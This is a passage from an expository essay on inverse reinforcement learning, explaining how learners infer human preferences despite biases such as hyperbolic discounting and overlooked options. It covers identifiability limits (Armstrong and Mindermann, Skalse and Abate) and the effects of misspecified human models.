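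Jarrett and colleagues point out that behaviour alone doesn't determine all these quantities, so a researcher has to assume some of them. If she wants to study a doctor's biases, she can fix the utilities at what she thinks a doctor ought to value, then infer how optimistic the doctor seems. To learn what the doctor values, she has to get the doctor's habits and biases from another source. If she assumed that the doctor had no habits, she would repeat the softmax learner's mistake. Jarrett and colleagues describe their results as "as-if" interpretations of behaviour, which make no claim about what is happening in the doctor's head.

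### Not noticing a way through

The walker who wanted noodles had a false belief about whether a shop was open and corrected it when she got there. People can also overlook something that is right in front of them. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Ho and colleagues, 2024) describes a pedestrian who stands in a bike lane while waiting to cross the road. She doesn't think of that part of the street as a bike lane. A learner that assumes she does might conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her.

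In one behavioural model, the person plans sensibly but uses her own simplified version of the transition function, called a construal, which may leave things out. The learner infers her utilities and her construal together.

In another example, a woman prefers a bakery to a fast-food chain. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. She assumes that she can't walk through any of the buildings, so she gets her coffee at the chain.

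Suppose a learner sees three of her walks in different neighbourhoods. On the first, the bakery is on the street, and she goes to it. On the other two, the bakery is in a courtyard, and she goes to the chain. Suppose also that when she thinks she can reach both places, she goes to the one she prefers with 95% probability. Before seeing the walks, the learner considers it equally likely that she prefers the bakery or the chain, and equally likely that she does or doesn't notice the unlocked buildings.

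| What she prefers | Notices the way through | Probability of these three walks |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.002 |
| Bakery | No | 0.950 |
| Chain | Yes | 0.045 |
| Chain | No | 0.050 |

A learner that assumes she notices everything considers only the two rows marked "Yes" and assigns a 95% probability to her preferring the chain. A learner that considers all four rows assigns a 91% probability to her preferring the bakery.

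Rane and colleagues tested simulated learners on the same kind of evidence. The learner that inferred only rewards was confident in a wrong answer, but the one that also inferred the walker's map got the correct answer.

One hundred people then saw the same walks. When the walker preferred the harder goal but overlooked the passages, 70% of them inferred her preference correctly, compared with 98% or 99% in the three easier cases. Their answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint learner's and 0.76 with the other learner's, but each correlation is based on only four data points.

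The instructions, which appear in the 2023 preprint by Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, had told people that some walkers might not pay attention to the passages. The result therefore shows that people can use this explanation when someone suggests it, but not how often they would think of it themselves.

The preprint lists cases where the same mistake could do more harm. Someone who doesn't claim financial aid may not know that she is eligible, and a driver who starts to merge into another car may not have seen it. The researchers also acknowledge that they knew in advance what their walkers might overlook and built it into the model, which nobody could do for every feature of a real street.

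If a learner allowed for every possible oversight, it could explain any choice by supposing the person hadn't noticed the alternatives. In the coffee example, the first walk prevents this because it shows what she does when the bakery is in plain view. With only the other two walks, the learner would be slightly more confident that she prefers the chain.

### Still finding out what she likes

A person may also not yet know what she enjoys. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries many kinds of films before discovering that she likes thrillers best. A recommendation system that treats her early choices as settled preferences will misjudge her tastes.

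They prove what an observer can infer under two assumptions about how she learns. The weaker assumption is that she is a no-regret learner, which means that her average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. Her regret is the total utility she has missed by not choosing her best option from the beginning.

An observer can then simply guess each time that her last choice was her favourite. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, following these guesses would lose at most 1 unit more in total than the limit on her own regret. When her choices also depend on the situation, the observer uses her last choice in the same situation, and the extra loss is at most 1 unit per situation.

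No method can guarantee much more than this. Suppose she watches a thriller every night. She may like thrillers and nothing else, or she may like every kind of film equally, and she has no regret in either case. The observer can't tell which is true, no matter how long she continues.

The stronger assumption is that she chooses by softmax, using her current estimate of each option's value, and that these estimates approach the truth. She then keeps watching other kinds of film occasionally, so the observer can infer how much she likes each kind from how often she watches it. To do this, the observer counts all her choices so far and finds the utilities that would produce those proportions.

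For example, suppose that she chooses thrillers and comedies equally often for the first 20 films, before she knows what she likes, and then chooses thrillers 80% of the time and comedies 20%. With α = 1, she values thrillers 1.39 units more than comedies. The observer would estimate the difference as 0.62 after 40 films, 1.21 after 200 and 1.37 after 2,000. Her early choices affect the estimate less as she watches more films, so the observer doesn't need to know when she stopped experimenting.

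Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the error shrinks in this way and calculate how fast. Their guarantee holds only if the observer knows α and the person has tried every option at least once, and it is weak for options she rarely chooses.

Both assumptions imply that her mistakes fade with experience, which isn't true of the smoker whose craving returns every morning. The researchers leave the study of people with lasting limits to future work.

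### Limits a person can plan around

Carla goes to the kiosk because she doesn't know that she fails to plan far enough ahead. If she knew, she might look at a map before she set out. Similarly, a woman who knows she forgets her keys can hang them on the door handle every night.

This habit gives a learner the same kind of evidence as Beth's detour. Suppose hanging up the keys is a nuisance of 0.1 units a day, and she would otherwise lock herself out one day in 50. If she still thinks the habit is worthwhile, she must dislike a lockout by at least 5 units. If she didn't know about her forgetfulness, she would take no precaution, and the learner would see only that she sometimes locks herself out, which would happen equally often whether she hated it or hardly minded.

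Most of the models described here leave out this kind of self-knowledge. The players in the gem puzzle don't allow for their own poor planning, and the woman looking for coffee trusts her incomplete map. Jarrett and colleagues' model is an exception, because the value of each future situation includes the mental effort it will require. A doctor who found it hard to depart from her habits could plan around this by referring unusual patients to a colleague. A learner that left out the effort might infer that she didn't care about those patients.

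People can also take precautions without knowing exactly what they are missing. Someone new in town can't list the passages she has overlooked, but she knows she is new and can ask for directions. If she doesn't suspect she is missing anything, the learner has to wait for a change she didn't plan, such as the bakery opening a door onto the street.

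## What behaviour alone cannot settle

So far, each learner has started with a short list, written by researchers, of limits that a person might have. Without such a list, a learner couldn't work out what Beth wants, even from a complete record of what she does in every situation.

In *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) explain why behaviour alone can't reveal what a person wants. They split a person into a utility function and a planner, which turns utilities into behaviour and contains all her foresight, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together. Many pairs produce the same behaviour, so the observer can't tell which pair is hers, just as someone who knows only that two numbers multiply to 12 can't work out what they are.

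Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every state, so watching her for longer would add nothing. Even so, they prove that any utility function can be paired with a planner that produces her behaviour.

### Four more explanations of a detour

Suppose Beth takes the long road whenever the donut shop is open and the short road whenever it is closed. She may prefer lunch at the cafe and expect to give in to a donut. But three much stranger explanations fit her behaviour equally well:

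- She is fully rational and wants to do exactly what she does. Taking the long road is worth 1 to her when the shop is open, taking the short road is worth 1 when it is closed, and everything else is worth 0.
- She wants nothing. Every outcome is worth 0 to her, and her planner would produce this behaviour whatever her utilities were.
- She always does what she least wants. Whatever she does is worth −1, everything else is worth 0, and her planner picks the worst option.

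Closing the donut shop was the best test of whether Beth's detour was a precaution, but it can't rule out any of these explanations, because they all account for her choices on the closed days too. The test worked earlier because the learner assumed that how much Beth likes each road doesn't depend on whether the shop is open.

The sensible explanation can also be reversed to describe a woman who behaves exactly like Beth but hates whatever Beth likes. Her utilities are Beth's from the running example multiplied by −1, and her planner chooses worse options and correctly predicts that it will keep doing so. At the shop door, she compares −5 for the donut with −1.67 for the cafe and takes the donut because it is worse. At the start, the short road is therefore worth −0.50 and the long road −0.89, so she takes the long road.

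An assistant that can't exclude any of these explanations can't be sure of helping. Suppose it has to choose Beth's lunch and knows only that one option is worth 1 unit to her and the other −1. If it always picks the cafe, she could lose 2 units, the maximum. If it tosses a coin, she loses 1 unit on average, whichever option she prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a proof by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that no strategy can guarantee an average loss below half the maximum. Watching Beth first doesn't improve this guarantee, since every utility function remains possible.

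Inverse reinforcement learning has always faced some ambiguity. Doubling all of a person's utilities doesn't change which option is best for her, so a learner can ignore that difference. Other ambiguities arise because the learner has seen only one environment. If the person chooses optimally, the learner could remove these by watching her in enough other environments. But if the learner doesn't know the person's planner, more environments may not help.

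### Why the simplest explanation isn't the sensible one

These alternatives look contrived, and scientists usually prefer simpler explanations, a rule known as Occam's razor. Later that year, Mindermann and Armstrong published a revised version of their argument, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They argue that the rule doesn't help here.

Simplicity here means low Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of something. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. A list of a million coin toss results usually needs a program about as long as the list itself.

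Any explanation of Beth's behaviour, sensible or strange, gives a way to compute that behaviour by running the planner on the utilities. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program that reproduces her behaviour.

The strange explanations are hardly longer. To describe a woman who wants to do exactly what she does, a programmer can take the behaviour program, add a line that gives a utility of 1 to whatever it outputs, and add another that picks the option with the highest utility. Describing a woman who wants nothing, or one who always does what she least wants, also takes only an extra line or two.

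A sensible explanation needs more information because it must specify how far each choice falls short of what the person wants. Mindermann and Armstrong give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, changes how much she will pay for something. A full description of her planner must specify how strong this effect is and why it is stronger for chocolate than for wine. Her behaviour shows what she pays, but not how much of that comes from anchoring and how much from liking chocolate.

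A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's starting probability for every extra bit in its program, so small differences in length have large effects. If the sensible explanation is 20 bits longer than a strange one, the learner starts with odds of about a million to one against it. Observing Beth never changes those odds, because both explanations fit everything she does.

The upside-down explanation is about as simple as the sensible one, because the two differ only by a couple of minus signs. Even if a learner happened to find Beth's real planner and utilities, it would have no reason based on simplicity to prefer them to their opposites.

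Mindermann and Armstrong prove that the strange explanations are close to the shortest possible, provided the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They only conjecture that sensible explanations are longer, based on the complexity of human biases and the long history of failed attempts to find a simple theory of human rationality.

Program length would at best slightly favour the sensible explanation, even if Beth's brain really does contain something like a planner and utilities. The shortest program for her behaviour might then describe them, but the strange explanations would be only a few lines longer.

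### Assumptions that have to come from elsewhere

To choose between two explanations that predict the same behaviour, a learner needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. It can't learn this assumption from observation, because whatever it observes will fit both explanations equally well.

In one example, a man at a spelling bee gets a letter wrong, swears, calls himself an idiot, blushes and looks at his feet. A learner that treats all this as plain behaviour could conclude that he wanted to misspell the word and then blush. But if it assumes that people show shame or regret when they fail to get what they wanted, it could infer that he wanted to spell the word correctly.

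With this assumption, preferring simpler explanations becomes useful again, because it is simpler to suppose that shame means roughly the same thing each time than that its meaning keeps changing. Armstrong and Mindermann also warn against a learner that tries to minimise shame instead of treating it as evidence about what people want.

Evans and colleagues also built normative assumptions into their learner for Alice and Beth. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that it was limited to six planners, none of which systematically chose bad options. They don't mean this as a criticism, since every learner needs some assumptions.

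Even with only six planners, the learner could conclude from Alice's route only that she was either naive or very noisy. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that a person with very noisy choices looks the same as one whose utilities hardly differ between restaurants. Softmax choice probabilities depend only on α multiplied by expected utility, so halving α and doubling every utility leaves them unchanged.

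Ruling out the strange explanations takes several assumptions:

- If people get what they want more often than chance would predict, Beth can't be the woman who always does what she least wants, or the upside-down version of herself.
- If people share a planner and differ only in their utilities, she can't be the woman who wants nothing, because that woman's planner would make everyone behave identically.
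- If people value things like lunch and short walks, and not the act of turning left on days when a certain shop is open, she can't be the woman who wants exactly what she does.

The third assumption is the hardest to replace. If a woman wanted exactly what she does, her choices would be perfectly rational, so assuming that people are fairly rational only makes this explanation of her behaviour more plausible.

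People make assumptions like these about each other every day, and they often agree about who is being irrational. A neighbour watching Beth faces the same ambiguity as a machine, so Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. A learner could try to use the same assumptions.

A system that relies on people's judgments to interpret behaviour would have to decide whose judgments to use. Mindermann and Armstrong cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently. They also describe a study by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Most people would agree about Beth and the donuts but might disagree about someone who works every weekend.

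One could also assume that people choose as well as their limits allow. Some researchers have suggested that many biases may have been good uses of limited brainpower in the environment where humans evolved. Mindermann and Armstrong reply that applying this idea in practice seems extremely difficult, and that it would treat what evolution selected for as what people want. For example, someone who eats every donut within reach may be doing what kept her ancestors alive, even though she wishes she wouldn't.

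### When the learner knows the limit

Suppose the learner is given that Beth is a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, along with her k and α and the probability that she takes each action in every state. It still can't determine her utilities, because softmax choice depends only on the differences between the options' values in a state. For example, adding 5 to the value of every option at a street corner leaves her choice probabilities there unchanged.

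Potential shaping changes a person's utilities without changing her behaviour. It lowers the value of everything she can do in some state by the same amount, and compensates by raising the utility of entering that state.

Suppose a diner has k = 1 and there are two states, a street and a restaurant. On the street, she can go home, which is worth 0, or go in. If she goes in, she eats one step later and the episode ends. Going in has a utility of −4, because she has to queue, and the meal has a utility of 10. From the street, going in is therefore worth −4 + 10/2 = 1.

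Now subtract 16 from the meal and add 8 to going in:

| | Going in | The meal | Value from the street | Total without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort, then pleasure | −4 | 10 | 1 | 6 |
| Pleasure, then regret | 4 | −6 | 1 | −2 |

With α = 1, she goes in 73% of the time in both cases. If the restaurant served several dishes, all of them would lose 16 units, so her choice among them wouldn't change either.

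A state's potential is the amount subtracted from everything in that state. Here the restaurant has a potential of 16 and the street has a potential of 0. The amount added on entering a state is its potential multiplied by the one-step discount, so entering the restaurant adds 16 × ½ = 8.

This small change turns a restaurant like Beth's cafe into one like her donut shop. Ignoring discounting, the diner should go in if effort is followed by pleasure, and go home if pleasure is followed by regret. Even a learner that knew her exact discount rate and observed her choices indefinitely couldn't tell which kind of restaurant it was.

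With exponential discounting, the two changes cancel however far the diner is from the restaurant. The new utility of moving from state s to state s′ is the old one plus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is the potential. With hyperbolic discounting, they cancel only when she is next door. If going in is three steps away, the extra 8 is worth 2 to her and the missing 16 is worth 3.2, which makes the restaurant 1.2 less attractive. To keep her behaviour the same, we would need another change, such as adding 1.2 to the utility of her first step towards it.

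Skalse and Abate prove that suitable adjustments always exist for naive and sophisticated planners, as long as the process must end within a fixed number of steps. They find the adjustments by working backwards from the end. The adjustments depend on how the person plans, so each type of planner has its own version of potential shaping. They also prove that two utility functions produce the same softmax behaviour in a given type of planner exactly when that type's version of potential shaping turns one into the other.

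The result for resolute planners is incomplete. A resolute person's choice in a state can depend on how long ago she made her plan, but her utilities can't, so the adjustments may not exist.

### What Beth would do without her weakness

To help Beth, an assistant might try to work out what she would choose without the discounting that makes donuts tempting. It would infer her utilities from her behaviour, then replace her hyperbolic discounting with exponential discounting and calculate the best plan. Skalse and Abate prove two theorems about this kind of replacement. Both theorems cover naive, sophisticated and resolute softmax planners and any way of discounting by delay. They again assume that the process ends within a fixed number of steps.

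Theorem 8 applies when the old and new discounting differ at any delay possible with the given number of states. Then, in some environment, whatever the person's true utilities, other utilities would produce the same observed behaviour but different behaviour under the new discounting.

Theorem 9 applies to nearly all environments, but only if the old and new discounting differ after a single step. The same problem then arises whenever the person's actions affect her chance of reaching at least one state from which the process continues.

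Under the conditions of either theorem, the other utilities can also be chosen so that they have a different best plan under exponential discounting. Hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 and exponential discounting with γ = 0.5 both halve an outcome's value after one step, so Theorem 9 doesn't apply to that pair. Theorem 8 does apply, because the weights after two steps are 1/3 and 1/4.

The problem arises even without temptation. The theorems apply equally to someone who discounts exponentially but very steeply, when the learner wants to know what she would do if she were more patient.

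The same ambiguity affects the earlier conclusion that Beth prefers the cafe. Suppose that the donut gives −10 on arrival and +30 one step later, that setting off down the short road gives −3 because she dislikes it, and that she chooses only at the start and at the shop door. At the door, the donut is worth −10 + 30/2 = 5, so she would go in. At the start, the short road is worth −10/4 + 30/5 − 3 = 0.50 and the long road is worth 0.89. These values are all the same as before, so she takes the same detour. But without discounting, the short road is worth −10 + 30 − 3 = 17 and the long road, with lunch at the cafe, is worth only 10, so an assistant that removed her discounting would send her to the donut shop.

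This is implausible for donuts, because people enjoy them while they eat them. But the learner assumed that fact rather than inferring it from Beth's route. It also assumed that walking has no utility of its own. The conclusion that she prefers the cafe depends on both assumptions.

Closing the donut shop rules out this alternative. With the shop shut, the original Beth takes the short road, while a Beth who dislikes that road by 3 units still takes the long one. This test assumes she dislikes the road equally on both days. Economists call this an exclusion restriction because it excludes a variable (here, whether the shop is open) from part of the utility function.

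### What exclusion restrictions can recover

Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2019), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, worked out how far exclusion restrictions can help when people are tempted. They studied sophisticated people who make a fixed number of decisions and discount the future with a present bias of β and a per-period discount factor of δ.

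They start by proving that without such restrictions, any β and δ will fit the data. In the last period there is no future to consider, so people's choices reveal their utilities directly. One period earlier, whichever β and δ we picked determine how much the future is worth to people, and we set current utility to account for the rest of their behaviour. Repeating this back to the first period gives a utility function that fits every choice.

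That utility function is unique because Abbring and colleagues, like most economists in this field, set the utility of one option to 0 in every state. This rules out potential shaping. In the restaurant example, we might assume leaving without eating is worth 0. Subtracting 16 from everything inside would make leaving without eating worth −16, so the assumption excludes the version with pleasure and then regret. Abbring and colleagues point out that choice data can't contradict this assumption, although it affects many predictions about how people would respond to a change.

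We still need to find β and δ. Suppose a medical screening is unpleasant today and brings a benefit of 10 units next period. With α = 1, a woman who has the screening half the time must find having it and skipping it equally good, so her dislike of it equals 10 × βδ. That is 9 units if βδ is 0.9, and 4 if βδ is 0.4. We can't tell from her choices whether the screening is very unpleasant or she gives the future little weight.

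Suppose other women would gain 14 units from the screening, perhaps because of their family history, but find it equally unpleasant. If 88% of them are screened, the extra 4 units of benefit have raised the log odds by 2, so 4βδ = 2. Then βδ is 0.5 and the unpleasantness of the screening is 5 units. This calculation relies on an exclusion restriction, the assumption that family history changes the benefit but not the unpleasantness.

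This comparison gives us only the product of β and δ. To separate them, we need a benefit that arrives at a different time. If a third group would gain the extra 4 units two periods later, the log of the odds rises by 4βδ², which is the same as 2δ:

| β | δ | Share of the third group who have the screening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 73% |
| 0.56 | 0.9 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 88% |

The first row describes women who are impatient but consistent, and the other two describe women with a strong present bias. With enough data, 73% is easy to distinguish from 88%, but distinguishing 86% from 88% would take well over a thousand women.

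Real data seldom contain comparisons this clean. Anything that makes a screening more valuable next year will probably make it more valuable the year after too. If the extra 4 units came in both periods, the log odds would rise by 4βδ(1 + δ). This equals 4 when β = 0.5 and δ = 1, and also when β = 1 and δ is about 0.62. Women with a strong present bias could therefore respond in the same way as women with none.

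Abbring and colleagues prove that two exclusion restrictions leave only a finite number of possible pairs of β and δ, except in special cases, such as when people don't respond to the future at all. But their analysis and simulations show that researchers can estimate the product βδ precisely and are likely to get much less precise estimates of β and δ separately.

They think this comes from using the wrong kind of evidence. These methods hold the present fixed and vary the future. This works well for finding a single discount factor, but it isn't designed to detect preference reversals, the defining sign of present bias.

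### Estimates from real choices

In 2019, Abbring and colleagues knew of only three studies that had estimated β and δ in models of this kind. In one, *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, Fang and Wang (2015) studied whether present bias and naivety help to explain why too few women have mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer. They found evidence of both.

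Fang and Wang also offered a proof that exclusion restrictions identify their model. Abbring and Daljord later showed that the proof was incorrect and incomplete, and that the main claim had no implications for whether choices identify the model. Abbring and colleagues still consider the model an excellent one for present bias and think choices may identify it, but they couldn't prove this for people who are partly naive. Without a proof, the estimates could still be right, but another mixture of present bias, naivety and dislike of mammograms might also fit the same decisions.

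The other two studies are Chan's work on welfare benefits, which Abbring and colleagues believe their results support, and a paper by Mahajan and Tarozzi. Mahajan and Tarozzi did allow for partial naivety, but in addition to choices they used surveys of people's beliefs and preferences, and evidence of how many people wanted a commitment device.

Some decision problems include an action that ends them, such as selling a house. Daljord and colleagues proved that in these problems the same kind of exclusion restriction can identify the weight on each delay separately, without assuming that the weights follow a hyperbola or any other shape.

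### Which assumptions are good enough

Mindermann and Armstrong suggest that a few minimal assumptions might let a learner infer the rest from enough data. Their theorem rules out inference when the learner assumes nothing about the planner or the utilities. Skalse and Abate assume a great deal about the planner but place no limits on the utility of any step in any state. Neither result applies to a learner that also knows roughly what people enjoy about food and walking.

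Such knowledge doesn't have to be exact. In the example where Beth dislikes the short road, we can reduce her dislike and adjust the donut's utilities to keep her behaviour the same. Without discounting, the donut beats lunch only if she dislikes the road by more than about 1.8 units. If the learner assigns high probability to a dislike below 1 unit, it can infer that she prefers the cafe to donuts of this kind.

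How much the ambiguity matters also depends on what is being predicted. Rawat and Rust describe a study that predicted how Danes would respond to a lower tax on new cars. Such a prediction can leave people's discounting unchanged. But to predict what Beth would do without her weakness, an assistant has to change the discounting in its model of her, and this is the change that Skalse and Abate's theorems apply to.

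Behaviour can sometimes show that a set of assumptions is wrong, even though it can't prove one right. Two exclusion restrictions may be just enough to find β and δ, so any further restriction gives a prediction that the data can contradict. Suppose the earlier groups of women gave β = 0.5 and δ = 1, and another group would gain the extra 4 units three periods later. About 88% of this new group should have the screening. If only 60% do, at least one assumption must be false. Women in this group may find the screening more unpleasant than the others do, or they may not expect to follow up on the results, but we can't tell which from the 60% alone.

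## What a wrong model of the person costs

Every learner has to assume something about how people choose, and no assumption will be exactly right. Statisticians call a model misspecified when it doesn't match the process that produced the data. In IRL, this means that the person doesn't choose the way the learner's behavioural model describes. The harm depends on whether a slightly wrong model leads to slightly wrong utilities or to completely wrong ones.

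Steinhardt and Evans's 2017 essay gives several examples of how a wrong model of a person can mislead a learner. A person walks to a cafe and finds it closed. A learner that assumes she knew the opening hours will infer that she wanted a walk. Another person takes a drug that doesn't work. She may believe that it works, she may have picked up the wrong pill, or she may want the side effects. These explanations fit the record equally well but imply different wishes.

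The person can also know more than the learner does. If Beth takes a detour because she has heard that the short road is flooded, a learner that doesn't know about the flood may wrongly attribute her detour to donuts. Mistakes about what she is able to do cause similar errors. If no buses were running but the learner thinks she could have caught one, it will infer that she dislikes buses. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, earlier work by Freedman and colleagues found that a wrong list of options can sometimes be catastrophic for inference.

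Long-term plans are hard to recognise because most records cover only part of them. Steinhardt and Evans describe a student who reads course notes online most days. An internet company may have years of her page views but no record of the exam she passed or the internship it led to. An algorithm given only the page views could infer that she likes reading course notes for its own sake.

This learner would predict her next evening well, and its error would show only when her circumstances changed. If the person who does 99 days of boring work to reach a goal found a shortcut, a learner that thought she enjoyed the work would wrongly predict that she would ignore it.

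### When a bias makes behaviour more informative

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured the harm that a wrong model of the person does. They used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true utilities.

Each learner's score is its log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the true utility function. If a learner starts by giving each of four candidate utility functions a probability of 25%, its log loss is 1.39. If it watches the person and raises the probability of the true candidate to 50%, its log loss falls to 0.69. If it instead lowers that probability to 1%, its log loss rises to 4.6, which is worse than if it had not watched at all.

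Chan and colleagues modeled eight kinds of biased person by changing one part of a rational planner at a time. One kind made random errors, another misjudged how far they could control chance events, and a third was too optimistic or pessimistic. A fourth gave losses too much weight, and a fifth judged an experience by its best moment instead of its total. The remaining three gave too little weight to the future, through a short planning horizon, a low discount factor or a form of hyperbolic discounting.

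The researchers first tested these people in 20 small random environments, with 64 possible utility functions in each. When the learner was given the bias and its exact strength, seven of the eight biases, all but the one about losses, could lead to better inference than perfect rationality did.

A second environment, a small grid with holes in the ice, shows why. One prize is worth 4 and another is worth either 0 or 1. A rational walker goes around a hole to reach the larger prize in both cases, so we can't tell from her route what the smaller one is worth. A walker who looks only five steps ahead goes for the smaller prize if it is worth 1 and ignores it if it is worth 0. Beth's detour is similarly informative because it sets both a lower and an upper limit on how much she likes the cafe.

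Random errors can also help an observer infer preferences. Someone who never makes a mistake picks the cafe every time, whether she prefers it by 1 unit or by 10. Under softmax choice with α = 1, she picks it 73% of the time if she prefers it by 1 unit and almost always if she prefers it by 10. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems perfectly rational behaviour reveals nothing about a person's utilities, while softmax behaviour identifies them completely.

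They found the same effect in a driving simulator, where a driver had to merge into traffic and the learner had to work out which of four utility functions the driver had.

| Steps the driver looks ahead | Log loss | Matching probability for the true utilities |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

The driver who looked seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars whatever her utilities were, so the learner could infer almost nothing about them. The more short-sighted drivers drove worse, but their choices revealed more about what they wanted, because those who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake.

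All these gains depend on the learner having the right model of the person. When Chan and colleagues gave the learner a softmax model instead, its log loss rose by far more than any bias had changed it under the right model, and in some cases it did worse than a learner that ignored the behaviour.

For example, Carla plans only two steps ahead. A learner starts by assigning equal probability to her preferring the cafe by 2 units and the kiosk by 2 units. She really prefers the cafe, but it is too far away for her to consider, so she goes to the kiosk. A softmax learner with α = 1 lowers the probability that she prefers the cafe to 12% after one such walk and to 0.25% after three. Its log loss rises from 0.69 to 2.1 and then to 6.0. A learner with the correct planning horizon stays at 0.69, because Carla would go to the kiosk whichever place she preferred.

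An approximate model of the bias is often enough to avoid most of this harm. In many of the simulations, a learner with the right bias but the wrong strength did much better than the softmax learner. This was true even when the learner confused two kinds of short-sightedness, modelling a short planning horizon as a low discount factor or the reverse.

Similarly, the ranges worked out earlier show that a learner with the wrong k can correctly infer from Beth's detour that she prefers the cafe to the donut, even if it badly misjudges how much she likes the cafe. The learner would need a precise value of k to learn more from her than from a rational person.

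The task is easier in the simulations than it would be with real people, because each simulated person has only one bias. The simulations are also more informative about short-sightedness than about temptation. The formula for hyperbolic discounting contains no forecast of how the person's preferences will change, so it can't distinguish Alice from Beth.

### How close the model has to be

If every model of a person is a little wrong, improving one is worthwhile only if the inferred utilities improve too. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies whether they do.

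They measured the error in the model by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's real behaviour. This is the average logarithm of each action's true probability divided by its probability in the model, weighted by how often the person takes each action. If Beth takes the long road 90% of the time and the model puts this at 80%, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.04. A perfect model has a divergence of 0. They measured the error in the inferred utilities by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters of the utility function.

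Their first theorem shows that a model can describe a person's choices almost perfectly and still lead a learner to the wrong conclusion about what she wants. It applies when actions vary continuously, like the setting of a heating dial that turns from 0 (cold) to 1 (hot). Suppose a woman likes a cool room but greatly overrates settings very close to 1. This range is so narrow that she would almost never choose a setting inside it, so a model that leaves out the quirk is almost perfectly accurate. But if the only setting on record is 1, a learner using that model infers that she likes a hot room.

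Hong and colleagues prove that, for any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, there can be a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like but whose utilities we would still infer badly. The squared error in those utilities would be more than half the largest possible, even if each recorded action were the one she was most likely to take. They consider such a case unlikely in practice, because her departures from the model would have to coincide exactly with the actions on record.

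Their second theorem gives a guarantee under two conditions. One is that a single utility function fits the person's behaviour best, which sets aside the ambiguities of the previous section. The other, strong log-concavity, concerns how the probability of an action changes with the utilities. If we plot the logarithm of that probability against a utility parameter, the curve must bend downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount c. It can therefore have only one peak. Both the real person and the model have to meet this condition. Then, averaged over possible sets of records,

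squared error in the utilities ≤ (2/c) × divergence of the model

The divergence is an average over the situations the person encounters. If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01, the squared error is at most 0.04, so the typical distance from the true parameters is at most 0.2. Because the bound applies to the squared error, halving that limit requires a model with a quarter of the divergence.

The second condition means that if raising a utility makes an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. This seems natural for most choices, since someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. But Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where the condition fails, because going up is the best move when a parameter is low or high but not in between.

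Beth violates it too, because she takes the detour only if the value she places on lunch is in a middle range. With the earlier numbers, she takes the short road when the later payoff of lunch is 10 or 40, but almost never when it is 25. So the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover a person who plans around temptation in this way. The learner may still infer Beth's utilities correctly, since what she does at the shop door separates the low payoff from the high one.

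Even where the guarantee applies, it can be weak. Hong and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the divergence when the learner has the wrong discount factor. With two actions, utilities no larger than 1, a true factor of 0.95 and an assumed factor of 0.98, this limit is 120. A model that gave each action a 50% chance, regardless of the person, would have a divergence of at most 0.69. The formula shows that the error disappears as the two factors converge, but it gives little information about the size of the error before then.

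Their experiments are more encouraging, because in every case small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred utilities. In three small grids, a walker could head for a distant goal of unknown value or take a nearer prize worth 1. The researchers made her underestimate the risk of slipping, or gave her a discount factor that was too low. They also used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. There, the learner had to infer where the pad was from simulated players, some of whom misjudged the power of their engines while others were still learning the game.

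The researchers then collected games from 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a program to imitate these players, and the learner had to infer the pad's location from the program's play. The learner started with a model of a near-perfect player. As that model moved in steps towards the imitation, the learner's estimate of the pad's location improved.

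This shows that inference errors caused by real human mistakes can shrink steadily as the model improves. But the learner's model moved straight towards the truth, and a researcher can't arrange that without knowing the truth. Hong and colleagues could build the imitation because they placed the pads and knew what the players were aiming for. Nobody knows for sure what someone who walks past a donut shop is aiming for. Each experiment also had only one unknown number, which left few ways for the inferred utilities to be wrong.

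### When the utilities can take any form

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) put no limits on the utility of each step and worked out which mistakes a learner can make about how a person chooses while still inferring what the person wants.

A softmax learner is fairly robust if it only has to identify the person's best actions. It succeeds even if her errors don't follow the softmax formula, as long as she sometimes takes every action and takes the best one in each situation more often than any other. This covers many kinds of noise, but not the smoker, whose most frequent choice isn't the best one for her. If the learner also has to correctly rank every other way of behaving, the only mistake it can safely make is using the wrong value of α. A learner that assumes perfect choices can't safely make any mistake about how the person chooses.

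None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong transition function. But in this first paper, Skalse and Abate counted any difference in the best actions as a failure. They thought a nearly correct discount factor would presumably lead to nearly correct conclusions, and left the question for later.

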